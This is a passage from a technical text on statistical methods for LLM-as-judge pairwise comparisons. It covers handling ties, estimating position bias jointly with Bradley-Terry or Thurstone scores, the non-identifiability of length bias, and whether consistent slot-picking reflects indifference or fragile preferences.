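In *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, Wainer (2022) compared four ways of handling ties, though between machine-learning algorithms rather than in language models' judgments. He ranked 16 classification algorithms by their accuracy on 132 datasets. Two algorithms tied on a dataset if the difference in their accuracy was small compared with its variation between subsets of the data. Wainer tried counting a tie as a full win for both algorithms, counting it as half a win for each, ignoring it, and using Davidson's model.

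One test checked whether the observed counts fell within each fitted model's predicted ranges. Across the full set of algorithms and datasets, a well-fitting model's 90% intervals should contain about 90% of the counts.

| Policy | Counts inside the 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Full win for both | 95% |
| Half a win for both | 92% |
| Tie ignored | 85% |
| Davidson's model | 38% |

Wainer concluded that the first three policies were equivalent and that Davidson's model was clearly worse, which was unexpected because the model was designed for ties. Davidson's model also did much worse on WAIC, a measure of predictive fit.

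There are several reasons not to apply this result to order-inconsistent pairs. WAIC can only compare models fitted to the same data, but each policy changes the data, and only Davidson's model also has to predict the ties. The paper's formula for the probability of a win "given no tie" still includes ties in its denominator. This may be a misprint, but a program that used the formula as written would predict too few wins. The half-win policy rounded up, so a single tie became a full win for each side, making the first two policies more alike than their names suggest.

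Policies can fit similarly well and still give different scores. In the running example, the first three policies give score gaps from 0.25 to 1.0, and each could fit its own version of the data well.

Wang, Song and colleagues looked for contradictions between language-model judges' verdicts, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C, and found that most involved ties. They tested a different policy, which adds up the judge's probabilities for each outcome over the two orders and chooses the outcome with the highest total. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the full method reduced the share of answer sets containing a contradiction from 15.22% to 4.40%.

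Accuracy against human-checked verdicts rose by 1.19 to 6.85 percentage points, depending on model size. But this measure counts a tie as an error whenever the correct verdict has a winner, so it favours methods that produce fewer ties.

A position effect creates such contradictions even in a perfectly steady judge. Suppose A is 0.7 better than B and B is 0.7 better than C. With b = 1, the choices between A and B and between B and C both flip when the order is swapped, so they count as ties, while A beats C in both orders because their gap is 1.4. This is a problem if you read a tie as equality, but a Bradley-Terry fit does not treat ties that way and can give the three options evenly spaced scores.

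### Ties the model may declare

An inferred tie comes from two opposite choices, but a judge can also declare a tie if the prompt allows it. Zarei and colleagues tested whether an "Equal" option makes verdicts more consistent. They measured *total order disagreement*, the share of pairs on which the judge chose the same slot twice or declared a tie in only one of the two orders.

Adding a tie option to a plain comparison of overall quality increased total disagreement between the two orders in six of eight combinations of judge and layout. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, the share of pairs where the model chose the same slot in both orders fell from 27.1% to 12.8%. But on another 26.4% of pairs, the model declared a tie in one order and chose a winner in the other, so total disagreement rose to 39.2%.

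When judges compared the summaries criterion by criterion, the Equal option worked much better together with *reflection*, the separate analysis of each summary described earlier. In all eight settings, using both reduced total disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with using neither. For GPT-4o-mini with the article last, the Equal option alone lowered the rate from 82.2% to 61.1%, and adding reflection lowered it further to 36.4%.

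However, most of the new agreement consists of ties. The table shows the results with reflection and the article last.

| Judge | Same winner in both orders, forced choice | Same winner, Equal allowed | Tie in both orders | Tie in one order | Same slot twice, Equal allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 8.9% | 54.7% | 27.1% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.5% | 13.2% | 59.0% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
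| GPT-OSS-120b | 60.8% | 23.6% | 64.3% | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.1% | 29.2% | 57.8% | 10.8% | 2.2% |

The judges declared all these ties even though the prompt told them to use ties sparingly. Every judge named a consistent winner much less often than under forced choice.

A declared tie that replaces a flip doesn't change a half-credit fit, because the flip already gave each option half a win. But a tie that replaces a consistent win shrinks the gap between the fitted scores. Suppose one of two systems wins three quarters of DeepSeek-V3.1's consistent verdicts, and pairs with one tie favour neither. With the percentages in the table, the fitted gap would be 0.72 under forced choice and 0.29 with the Equal option. The Equal option would compress the scale while lowering disagreement.

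The remaining verdicts can still show order effects. Among the pairs on which GPT-4o-mini chose a summary in both orders, it chose the same slot twice in 42% to 51%, depending on the layout. For GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, the range was 7% to 21%.

Declared ties are somewhat better evidence of closeness than flips. In the plain comparison, pairs that a judge called equal in both orders had an average similarity of 0.893, against 0.865 for pairs on which it chose a summary both times. That difference is about 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.11 between flipped and consistent pairs under forced choice. The criteria show a similar pattern. With both changes in place, the median disagreement was 4.0% for fluency, where judges mostly declared ties, and 42.7% for informativeness, where the summaries differed in which facts they included.

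But how readily a judge declares a tie also depends on the judge and its settings. In the plain comparison, DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, while GPT-5-mini did in 17% to 26% of its verdicts on the same summaries. GPT-OSS-120b declared ties in 12.7% of verdicts at low reasoning effort, 5.8% at medium and 2.3% at high, with one run at each setting. An analyst who combines several judges therefore needs a separate tie parameter for each, as in *EigenBench*, and needs to re-estimate it whenever the settings change.

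## Estimating the order effect together with the scores

Averaging, half credit and dropping pairs all discard the record of which option came first. If the analyst keeps that record, one fit can estimate the scores and the position effect b together, which removes the compression as well as the bias. This works only if b is close to constant and the design allows it to be estimated from the data.

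### The position term

Davidson and Beaver's 1977 model adds the position effect b to the Bradley-Terry log-odds of choosing the first-shown option. Ordinary logistic regression can fit it with one extra column, which holds a 1 for every comparison. At the best-fitting values, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, as it does without b. The predicted number of choices for the first-shown option, totaled over all comparisons, also equals the actual number.

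The running example's log-odds of 1.5 and −0.5 again give d = 0.5, half their sum, and b = 1, half their difference. Unlike averaging log-odds, the joint fit can estimate these values from verdicts alone. If the better option wins 82 of 100 comparisons from the first slot and 38 of 100 from the second, the joint fit gives d = 0.51 and b = 1.00, while averaging the two win rates gives a score gap of about 0.40.

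With 100 comparisons in each order, the standard error is 0.17 for the gap of 0.5 and 0.13 for the averaged gap of 0.40, so both gaps are about three standard errors from zero. Estimating b therefore restores the size of the gap but doesn't make it easier to tell which option is better.

Published values of b can be on different scales. Glickman writes the order effect as α/2, so α is 2b, while Zhang and colleagues use a parameter equal to b/2. A reported value of 1 could therefore mean a b of 0.5, 1 or 2.

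The model can also include declared ties. In a version from 1988 that Glickman attributes to David, the probabilities that the first-shown option wins, ties or loses are in the proportions

e^((d+b)/2) : ν : e^(−(d+b)/2)

where d is now the first option's score minus the second's. As in Davidson's model, the ratio of wins to losses doesn't depend on ν.

The Thurstone version works the same way, with b in probit units. The running example's two probabilities correspond to 0.91 and −0.31 on this scale, which gives a gap of 0.30 and a b of 0.61. If each option has its own variance, the analyst must decide whether to add b before or after dividing by √(vᵢ + vⱼ). Adding it before dividing makes position matter less for options with more variable utilities.

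### One b for each judge

Judges differ in both the size and the direction of their order effects, so a fit to several judges needs a separate b for each. *DIAL* gives every judge its own scores as well. Liu and colleagues instead let all judges share one set of scores, which each judge multiplies by its sensitivity γ:

log-odds for judge k = γₖ [ s(first) − s(second) ] + bₖ

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, model the order effect as a position term common to all judges plus a deviation for each judge. On MT-Bench they estimate a common term of −0.165, which means that the average judge favours the second slot, and the deviations have a standard deviation of 0.337. If the deviations are normally distributed, about three judges in ten favour the first slot.

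Katoch and colleagues treat the average effect as confirmed, but their printed 95% interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero. The plus sign may be a misprint, because the printed interval is not symmetric around the estimate. An upper limit of −0.076 would make it symmetric and exclude zero.

### Flips and fits can give different values

Half the logarithm of the ratio of first-slot flips to second-slot flips also estimates b. Liu and colleagues used conditional logistic regression in their held-out test of the compression factor. This method gives the same value as the formula when a judge sees each pair once in each order. They added a correction that keeps the estimate finite if all flips are of the same type.

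Both methods assume that the two answers on a pair are independent. If the answers share their random variation and b is 1, every flip favors the first slot, so the ratio is infinite. The joint fit still gives b = 1, because the better option wins 82% of the time from the first slot and 38% from the second. Shared variation affects the joint fit's error bars but not its estimates.

For real judges, b estimated from flips can be much larger than b from a joint fit. When Zarei and colleagues put the article before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1's flips gave a b of 2.0. But the model chose the first slot in only about 76% of all its verdicts, so a joint fit would give about 1.1 if the four systems were equally good. An analyst who takes b from the flips and holds it fixed while fitting the scores could therefore overcorrect.

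### When the data can determine b

An option that always appears first could owe its wins to quality or to position. Whether the data can separate the two depends on the loops in the design. Suppose a judge has compared A with B, B with C, and C with A. Adding the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A cancels the scores:

(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0

Around a loop of comparisons, the score differences cancel and only the position effects remain. Each step adds the position effect b if its starting option came first and subtracts b if it came second. *DIAL* proves that if the comparisons connect all the options, b is identifiable exactly when at least one loop has a nonzero total.

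| Design | Total around a loop | Is b identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| One pair in both orders | 2b | yes |
| Every pair from a fixed list of three, earlier option first | b | yes |
| Baseline always first, candidates compared only with it | no usable loop | no |
| Each new version first, compared only with its predecessor | no usable loop | no |
| Every old system first against every new system | 0 | no |

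Showing one pair in both orders is enough to estimate the order effect for the whole design, where b is the amount added to the log-odds of choosing the option shown first. Comparing three options with one another also determines b, whatever order each pair is shown in. For example, suppose A, B and C have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, b is 1, and the options are always shown in that order. The log-odds are 1.5 for A over B, 1.5 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Without an order effect, the first two would add up to the third, but their sum exceeds it by 1, which is b. In any arrangement of orders, each comparison around the loop from A to B to C and back to A adds or subtracts b, and three such terms can't cancel out.

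In the last three designs, we can assign each option a level so that the first-shown option is always exactly one level above the second. Adding c times its level to each option's score and subtracting c from b then leaves all the predictions unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues reach a stricter conclusion, that showing a pair in only one order always confounds preference with position. Their model gives each pair its own preference instead of deriving it from scores, so results on one pair provide no information about another. Loops of comparisons help under Bradley-Terry only because pairs with an item in common share that item's score.

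#### Identifiable does not mean precise

A fixed list determines b much less precisely than a balanced order. If the options are nearly equal and b is small, comparing all pairs from a list of n options in one order gives

(n − 2) / (3n)

of the information about b that the same number of balanced comparisons would give. That is 11% for three options and 27% for ten. The imprecision also passes into the scores. With ten options in a fixed list, estimating b raises the standard error of the gap between the first and last options by about half. With a balanced order, it hardly changes the standard error.

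The fixed list also depends more on the Bradley-Terry model being right. Suppose a judge has no order effect, but its preferences level off as gaps grow, so that its log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1.6 rather than 2 for A over C. In the fit, the missing 0.4 would appear as a position effect. Showing the same pairs in both orders would reveal that b is zero.

In a baseline design, reversing only 10% of each candidate's comparisons gives 36% of the information about b that an even split would give. This is consistent with the earlier one-sided test, where the fits with a position term remained stable with only 5% of the swapped judgments.

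Data from a second judge can also help estimate the order effect. Suppose one judge always saw the baseline first, while another saw both orders and responded to the same underlying scores. The second judge's data determine the score gaps between the candidates. The first judge's results then show how its choices change with the gap, and its b is the preference that would remain at a gap of zero. *DIAL* proves a general version of this result for judges whose scores share a common structure.

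### Why length and style are different

It would be convenient to correct for a preference for long or well-formatted answers in the same way, by adding a term for the difference in length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, a paper by Xu and colleagues from July 2026, proves that comparisons alone cannot determine such a term if every text has its own score. Let xᵢ be the length of text *i* and c the judge's preference for length. Then for any number δ, the changes

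sᵢ → sᵢ + δxᵢ and c → c − δ

leave every predicted probability the same.

For example, suppose a long text beats a short one by 0.5 in log-odds after the fit has removed the position effect. The long text could be better by 0.5 with no bias toward longer texts, equally good with a bias of 0.5, or worse by 0.5 with a bias of 1. Swapping the order doesn't distinguish these cases, because each text keeps its length. The position effect is identifiable because the same text can appear in both slots.

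The researchers confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. They changed c, refitted everything else and measured how much worse the model fitted the data. The difference was zero to four decimal places in every set and stayed zero when they increased the number of comparisons 26-fold. An analyst who fits c anyway gets an answer, but only because the penalty or prior distribution determines it. Using the prior amounts to assuming that length is unrelated to quality.

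That assumption can make the results worse. The researchers simulated a judge with no bias and measured *top-k recall*, the share of the truly best items that a method finds. Recall was 0.86 for plain Bradley-Terry scores and 0.79 for a model with terms for length and position. The researchers attribute the drop to estimating a coefficient that should be zero. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two terms, but the length term is the more likely cause because only it can absorb real differences in quality.

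The same model raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 with five inexpensive real judges that did favour elaborate answers, on test items built so that elaboration was unrelated to quality. On SummEval, where longer summaries tend to be better, correcting for length lowered recall from 0.52 to 0.43.

The position estimates do not have this problem. Across the paper's 15 judges, b ranged from −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat to 1.74 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. It was 1.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8, yet plain Bradley-Terry scores from their verdicts in both orders identified all of the best items. A model with a strong order effect can therefore still judge well, at least when the best items are clearly better than the rest, as they were here.

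The researchers dealt with length in a way that resembles showing both orders. They wrote a short and a long version of each text and gave both versions the same score. Moving c by 1 from its best value then made the fit clearly worse, and the difference grew as they added texts.

Preferences for a judge's own model family can be equally hard to separate from quality. Liu and colleagues give an example with two model families, each supplying one candidate and one judge. If each judge chooses each candidate half the time, the candidates may be equally good and the judges unbiased, or one candidate's score may be higher by 1 and each judge's family effect may offset the difference. An unbiased judge would choose the better candidate 73% of the time in the second case, compared with an even split in the first. Adding a judge from a third family therefore distinguishes the two cases, provided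 that judge favours neither candidate's family.

### Estimating b from the average probability

In 2024, Liusie and colleagues proposed a correction that needs only one call per pair. If the order is random, the text shown first is on average as good as the second. If the average probability that the judge gives the first text differs from 50%, the difference must then come from the judge's position bias.

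In the simpler of their two versions, the analyst subtracts this average from every probability and treats the result as proportional to the score gap. In the Bradley-Terry version, the analyst converts the average probability p̄ to log-odds and uses it as a fixed position effect:

b ≈ ln [ p̄ / (1 − p̄) ]

In the running example, the model picks the first slot with probability 82% when the better option is first and 62% when it is second. The average is 72%, which gives b = 0.94. A single call with the better option first then gives a gap of 1.5 − 0.94 = 0.56, and a single call with it second gives 0.44. Both are close to the true gap of 0.5.

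The approximation gets worse as the gap between the options grows. Averaging probabilities shrinks the estimate of b, just as averaging over orders shrinks the estimate of the gap. The table shows the estimate of b for a judge whose true b is 1, if all pairs have the same gap and the better option comes first half the time.

| True gap | Average first-slot probability | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|
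| 0.5 | 72% | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 55% | 0.20 |

The method also requires that the order be unrelated to quality. If better texts tend to come first, the average rises for that reason too, and the correction removes part of the real difference.

Liusie and colleagues reported that with many texts, their framework could perform about as well with 2% of the comparisons as with all of them. This result applies to the whole framework, including how it combines probabilities into scores, and not to the bias correction alone. Mark Gales, one of the authors, later co-wrote *Who can we trust?*, which used both orders and averaged the results.

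Fitting the order effect b jointly with the scores also needs only one judge call per pair, provided the design contains suitable loops. Because the joint fit accounts for each pair's score gap, it doesn't shrink the estimate of b when the gaps are large. The shortcut saves a little computation but no judge calls, so a joint fit is usually the better choice.

### A model with several biases

The full model of Liu and colleagues, OSCAR, adds length and family terms to the judge-specific form:

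log-odds for judge k = γₖ [ s(first) − s(second) ] + bₖ + cₖL + fₖF

L is the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' lengths, divided by its standard deviation over the dataset. F is 1 if only the first answer comes from the judge's own model family, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. Ties count as half a win. The analyst constrains the scores to sum to zero and sets one reference judge's sensitivity to 1. Without the second constraint, doubling all the scores and halving all the sensitivities would not change any prediction.

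The length term doesn't conflict with the proof by Xu and colleagues. Here each score belongs to a language model that has answered many prompts, and the length of its answers varies between prompts, so the data can determine cₖ. But the data can't show whether the judge favours longer answers out of bias or because a model's longer answers really are better.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 65,208 published judgments from four datasets with 10 to 20 judges each. They fitted it to the judgments on two thirds of the prompts and predicted the verdicts on the rest. The table gives the average log loss of these predictions. Always predicting 50% would give a log loss of 0.693.

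| Dataset | Sensitivity only | With position | With length | With family | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-House | 0.623 | 0.482 | 0.622 | 0.623 | 0.481 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.609 | 0.505 | 0.605 | 0.609 | 0.500 |
| MT-Bench | 0.521 | 0.437 | 0.519 | 0.520 | 0.436 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.615 | 0.529 | 0.609 | 0.612 | 0.522 |

Adding a position term lowered the loss by 14% to 23%, far more than adding a length or family term. Giving each judge its own sensitivity helped much less. With all three bias terms included, using the same sensitivity for every judge raised the loss by 0.006 to 0.015.

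These figures measure how well the model predicts the judges' verdicts when it knows the order of the answers. A judge that always picks the first answer is easy to predict, even though its verdicts contain no information about quality. The reduction therefore shows how much position influences the judges, but not how much the scores improve.

Human votes provide a more direct test of the scores. Liu and colleagues used the scores fitted to the judges' verdicts on MT-Bench to predict 1,689 human votes on the same answers. Including position in the fit lowered the loss by about 1.5%, from 0.569 to 0.560 (95% interval for the difference, 0.002 to 0.014). This improvement was much smaller than the one in predicting the judges' verdicts.

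#### Confidence intervals

Judgments of the same prompt tend to err in the same direction, because the judges read the same answers. Liu and colleagues therefore treat each prompt, rather than each judgment, as the independent unit when they calculate error bars. In the simulations with five judges described earlier, which used between 1,000 and 10,000 judgments, the full model's 95% intervals for the win probabilities contained the true value 94.4% to 95.2% of the time. When the error bars were calculated as if all judgments were independent, with the same estimates, the intervals contained the true value only 83% to 84% of the time.

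The simulated judges had the kinds of bias that the model includes, so good coverage in these simulations shows that the intervals work when the model is right. The simulations did not test how the intervals perform when b varies in ways the model omits.

### If b is not constant

A fit with a single b can correct only the average order effect. The table shows what a pair with a true gap of 0.5 contributes to the scores when the fit uses b = 1 but the order effect on that pair is different.

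| True b for the pair | Both orders | Better option always first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 1.5 |

If a pair is shown in only one order, the estimated gap between the two scores is off by the full difference between the pair's own order effect b and the fitted b, which can reverse the ranking. Showing the pair in both orders makes the errors much smaller and keeps the better option ahead. An analyst who estimates b therefore still benefits from balancing the orders, even though the fit doesn't strictly need it.

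#### Effects that depend on strength

Glickman developed a model for chess in which the advantage of moving first depends on the average strength of the two players. Without ties, and in the notation used here, it replaces b with

b₀ + b₁ · (sᵢ + sⱼ)/2

If option *i* comes first, the log-odds of choosing it become

(1 + b₁/2) sᵢ − (1 − b₁/2) sⱼ + b₀

A positive b₁ thus gives an option's score more weight in the first slot than in the second.

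A model with a constant b can miss such an effect. Suppose b₀ is 0, b₁ is 0.5 and the scores are spread evenly around zero. The judge favours the first slot when both options are good and the second when both are poor, so the fitted b is near zero. In a balanced design, the fit then leaves the gaps among the best and worst options compressed. Small gaps shrink to 79% of their true size where the average score is 2 or −2, but hardly shrink in the middle of the scale.

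Glickman's evidence from chess is weak. In 11,802 decisive games between players of similar rating, White's advantage seemed to rise slightly among the strongest players, but Glickman calls this result "less conclusive" than the finding that stronger players draw more often. Yin and colleagues found that the slot a language model favours can depend on how good the options are, which suggests that a term like b₁ is worth testing for language models.

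#### Effects that depend on the task and prompt

The evidence that b changes between tasks and prompts is stronger, and the estimates by Xu and colleagues add to the cases described earlier. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a b of −4.7 when comparing news summaries and 0.05 when comparing answers made of true and false statements. GPT-4o-mini's b differed less between the same two tasks, at −1.14 and −0.84.

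*DIAL* includes a statistical test of whether two judges have the same order effect b. An analyst can easily use it to compare known conditions, such as two prompt layouts or two kinds of task, by treating them as separate judges. If b differs, the analyst can give each condition its own b, but the design must still allow b to be estimated within each condition.

Variation in the order effect from pair to pair, which GPT-4o-mini showed in the tests by Zarei and colleagues, is harder to correct because one verdict in each order gives very little information about a single pair's b. *DIAL* tested how much damage this variation does in a simulation where four judges compared ten options. One option of each pair came first 75% of the time, and each judge's order effect varied randomly between pairs. The fit used one b per judge and combined the judges' verdicts with 800 simulated human votes.

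As the standard deviation of the position effects rose from 0 to 1, the rank correlation between the fitted and true scores fell from 0.98 to 0.93. This was still higher than the 0.89 from the human votes alone, and higher than the correlation from a fit without a position term. The typical error in the estimated average b rose from 0.04 to 0.11.

So a single b can still work when the order effect varies a good deal at random. But the simulated variation was unrelated to the options' quality, and much of it cancelled out over many pairs and four judges. Variation related to quality, or affecting all of one option's comparisons, would not cancel out.

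## Whether always picking one slot expresses indifference

A model that picks the same slot in both orders may be indifferent between the two options, or it may have a preference that the position effect overrides. Recording half a win for each option is correct if the model is indifferent, but otherwise it hides the preference. Researchers have no outside standard for a model's own preferences, so what the fitted scores mean depends on which interpretation they adopt.

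### The indifference hypothesis

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that some models have learned to express indifference by always giving the same letter, because they have to answer A or B even when they have no preference. Averaging over the two orders then turns "always A" into an even split, which is how a Thurstone model represents indifference.

Their example is a choice that GPT-4o made between a sum of money and a car:

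| Sum offered | Answer with money as option A | Answer with money as option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | B | A | the car both times |
| $3,000 | A | A | one of each |
| $10,000 | A | B | the money both times |

GPT-4o's choice clearly depends on the amount, and it changes somewhere between a sum that is too small and one that is large enough. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o is roughly indifferent at $3,000.

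Across many models, Thurstone utilities predicted choices left out of the fit much more accurately when the researchers averaged over both orders. They call this strong evidence that order effects are a learned way of signalling neutrality. They also looked at five randomly chosen low-confidence pairs for each of two models. GPT-4o often leaned towards A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B.

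### A constant position effect predicts the same results

Suppose instead that GPT-4o has a real preference at $3,000, and a constant position effect, b, favours the first option. Assume also that it always gives its more probable answer and that its utility for money rises with the logarithm of the amount. It then picks whichever option comes first when the difference in utility between the money and the car is smaller than b. The six answers fit any value for the car between about $1,730 and $5,480. For example, GPT-4o could value the car at $5,000, and so prefer it to $3,000, but still answer A in both orders.

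The gain in held-out accuracy from averaging the two orders doesn't separate the two readings either, because averaging removes the position effect whether or not the model is indifferent. Suppose a model with b = 1 always gives its more probable answer, and the true gaps are spread evenly between −3 and 3. It prefers one option in practically every pair, but its choice flips with the order in the third of pairs whose gap is between −1 and 1. If each pair appears in one random order, even perfect scores predict only half of those choices correctly, so accuracy can't exceed 83%. Averaging turns these pairs into even splits, and perfect scores then predict every remaining pair.

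The uniform direction of the flips is what one would expect from a fixed placeholder letter, but also from a constant b.

A good fit is weak evidence of what the scores mean. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Thurstone utilities for seven recent models predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%. Yet when the researchers promised a model an outcome it ranked highly as a reward for good writing, judges preferred the result to text written for a low-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time (95% interval, 48.7% to 53.6%). Text written under a plain instruction to make an effort won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the models were able to write better and the judges were able to detect the improvement.

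### Data that could separate the readings

Comparisons with third options can show whether two options that flip are equal. Suppose X has a score of 0.5 and Y a score of 0, b is 1, and the model always gives its more probable answer. X and Y flip when compared directly. But a third option with a score between −1 and −0.5 loses to X in both orders and flips against Y. One with a score between 1 and 1.5 beats Y in both orders and flips against X. If X and Y were equal, every third option would give the same result against both. One could test whether the car and the $3,000 are equal by comparing each with the same holidays, laptops and other sums.

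Comparisons with third options can rule out exact equality between two options, but they can't show whether a model always picks A as a convention for small gaps or because a position bias overrides those gaps. A model that names the better option when the gap exceeds some threshold, and otherwise answers A to signal that the choice hardly matters, gives the same answers on every pair as a model with a position effect of that size. The distinction doesn't matter for the fitted scores, since the gap is real in both cases.

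Whether always picking one slot expresses indifference does matter for how one describes the model, and a tie option could help test it. If "always A" means "no preference", a model that is allowed to declare ties should do so on the pairs where it would otherwise flip. In the judging experiments by Zarei and colleagues, declared ties replaced flips only for some models and prompts, and the two items in a flipped pair were hardly more similar than those in a consistent pair.

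*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models decline to choose when asked about their own values. The study asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of answers were neutral. Forced choice therefore produces a preference in many comparisons where the model would not state one if neutral answers were allowed.

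The researchers ranked the values using only the decisive answers to the abstract questions, and correlated this ranking with one based on forced choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions raised the correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Allowing them in the dilemmas too brought the correlation near or below zero for many models, because too few decisive answers remained.

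These neutrality rates make widespread indifference more plausible, but "Depends" doesn't mean the same thing as "Equal Preference". A model may answer "Depends" when asked to choose between honesty and privacy even if it has a strong preference in each particular situation. The study also varied which answers were available, rather than the order of the options. The decisive test would be to ask about the same pairs both with neutral answers available and as forced choices in each order, then check whether the neutral answers fall on the pairs where the choice changes with the order.

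#### Confident contradictions

A model can be confident in both of two contradictory verdicts, although one would expect an indifferent model to be unsure. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models decide which of two passages better answered a search query. They counted a pair as a tie if the model's verdicts in the two orders contradicted each other, which happened for between 24% and 45% of pairs. In about 75% of these ties, the model gave its answer a probability above 0.95 in both orders.

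In the logistic model, this requires a position effect of at least 2.9 on those pairs. An effect that large rules out random choice but not a learned convention, because a model that always answers A when indifferent would do so with high confidence.

The pairs on which the models flipped are more informative. Human assessors had graded the passages, and nearly a third of the comparisons between a top-graded passage and an irrelevant one ended in a tie. Either the models couldn't detect a difference that was plain to the assessors, or they detected it and the position effect outweighed it. When a model picked the same passage in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. But these are relevance judgments, and a model may flip for other reasons when it states its own preference.

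### Fragile preferences

*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) provides the most direct evidence against reading every flip as indifference. It tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on two tasks, choosing the stronger of two résumés and choosing the better wall colour for a child's room. It also tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the colour task. Each task had four tiers of quality, and both options in a pair came from the same tier. The researchers selected pairs in which neither option won consistently.

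The table shows how often each model chose the first option at temperature 1, over equal numbers of comparisons in the two orders.

| Task and tier | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours: Ideal | 98% | 73% | 72% | 91% |
| Fair | 89% | 15% | 86% | 16% |
| Plain | 31% | 20% | 60% | 4% |
| Harsh | 21% | 15% | 16% | 2% |
| Résumés: Best | 100% | 63% | 82% | – |
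| Good | 23% | 11% | 83% | – |
| Mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% | – |
| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

Every model favoured the first option in the top tier and the second in the bottom tier, though the models switched at different points. Assuming the two colours in each pair are equally good, b falls from about 3.9 to about −1.3 for GPT-4o-mini's colour choices. A term like Glickman's b₁, which ties the position effect to the average score of the two options, could describe this pattern.

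With three options, the preference also moved to later positions as quality fell, but not always to the last. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini chose the middle colour every time in the Plain tier.

These results make it unlikely that the models were giving a single placeholder answer. The slot a model defaults to changes with the quality of the options, so "always A" can't be its general way of signalling indifference. The models also favoured a position even though the prompts asked for the name of the colour or the candidate, which left no letter to default to.

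#### Robust, fragile and indifferent

Yin and colleagues then asked whether a model whose answers flipped still had a preference. They compared each model's answers at temperature 0 with its answers at temperature 1 and sorted preferences into three classes. The last column gives the equivalent of each class in the logistic model with a constant b.

| Class | Temperature 0, both orders | Temperature 1, both orders pooled | Logistic model |
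|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | same option twice | that option wins more than half | gap larger than the position effect |
| Fragile | same slot twice | one option wins more than half | gap smaller than the position effect, but not zero |
| Indifferent | same slot twice | even split | gap of zero |

In the running example, the model has a fragile preference. At temperature 0 it picks the first slot in both orders, and at temperature 1 it picks the better option 60% of the time.

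In the paper's illustration, option *a* has a utility of 5, option *b* has a utility of 5.1, and the first slot adds a bonus of 0.2. Without noise, whichever option comes first wins. Adding noise spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's utility makes *a* win 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and *b* win 87.5% of the time when it comes first. Over both orders, *b* wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals a preference that doesn't show without noise.

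At temperature 0, the three models took the same slot at least 98% of the time on every colour pair. For the main tests, the researchers collected 600 choices per pair at temperature 1, and eight of the 12 colour pairs showed a significant preference. (The printed p-values match one-sided tests, and doubling them for two-sided tests would leave seven.) Llama 3 8B had the clearest preference, choosing hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time. Five of the 12 résumé pairs showed a preference, and the largest was a 66% to 34% split, again for Llama 3 8B.

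At temperature 0, a model with a fragile preference picks its less preferred option in one of the two orders. Yin and colleagues call this choosing a strictly inferior option. The option is inferior by the model's own choices at temperature 1, not by an outside standard, and most of the preferences were weak. Because the researchers selected pairs without a consistent winner, the counts don't show how common fragile preferences are in general.

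The "indifferent" class is less certain than the other two, because a strong position effect can hide a preference at temperature 1 as well. GPT-4o-mini always chose the first of the Best résumés, and Claude 3 Haiku always chose the second of the Weak ones, so the two résumés in each pair were bound to split the choices evenly. With a preference of d = 0.5 and a position effect of b = 5, the better option would win 50.3% of choices, which 600 calls can't distinguish from 50%. At temperature 2 it would win 51.8%, so raising the temperature further could uncover some of these preferences, if the answers remain usable.

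Comparisons between men and women with similar résumés show that a position effect can hide a large preference. In the Good tier, GPT-4o-mini chose the first candidate 40.6% of the time when a woman came first and 6.2% when a man did. In log-odds, these are −0.38 and −2.72. Half their sum gives a position effect of about −1.5, and half their difference gives a preference for the woman of about 1.2, though the particular names may account for part of that preference. If every pair had these log-odds, the model at temperature 0 would pick the second candidate in both orders. A researcher who read this as indifference would miss a preference more than twice as large as the one in the running example.

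Yin and colleagues conclude that averaging can't fully correct order effects, since a model that always picks one slot gives both options the same score. This is right for a single pair at temperature 0. In a larger set, comparisons with other options may still give the two different scores.

### Order as one more source of variance

A broader objection to utility scores is that, on some pairs, the order of the options determines the answer more than their content does, so the preferences are weak at best and the fit may be measuring something else. One reply is that a Thurstone model allows for this, because its fitted variances include variation from all sources, including order.

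The reply works if b is the same for every pair. The fit can then approximate the averaged order effect by adding b²/2 to every option's variance, which changes the unit of the scale but not the ranking.

But order isn't random variation in the usual sense, because the researcher chooses it. And when someone asks a model a question only once, the options appear in one order, so the effect doesn't average out.

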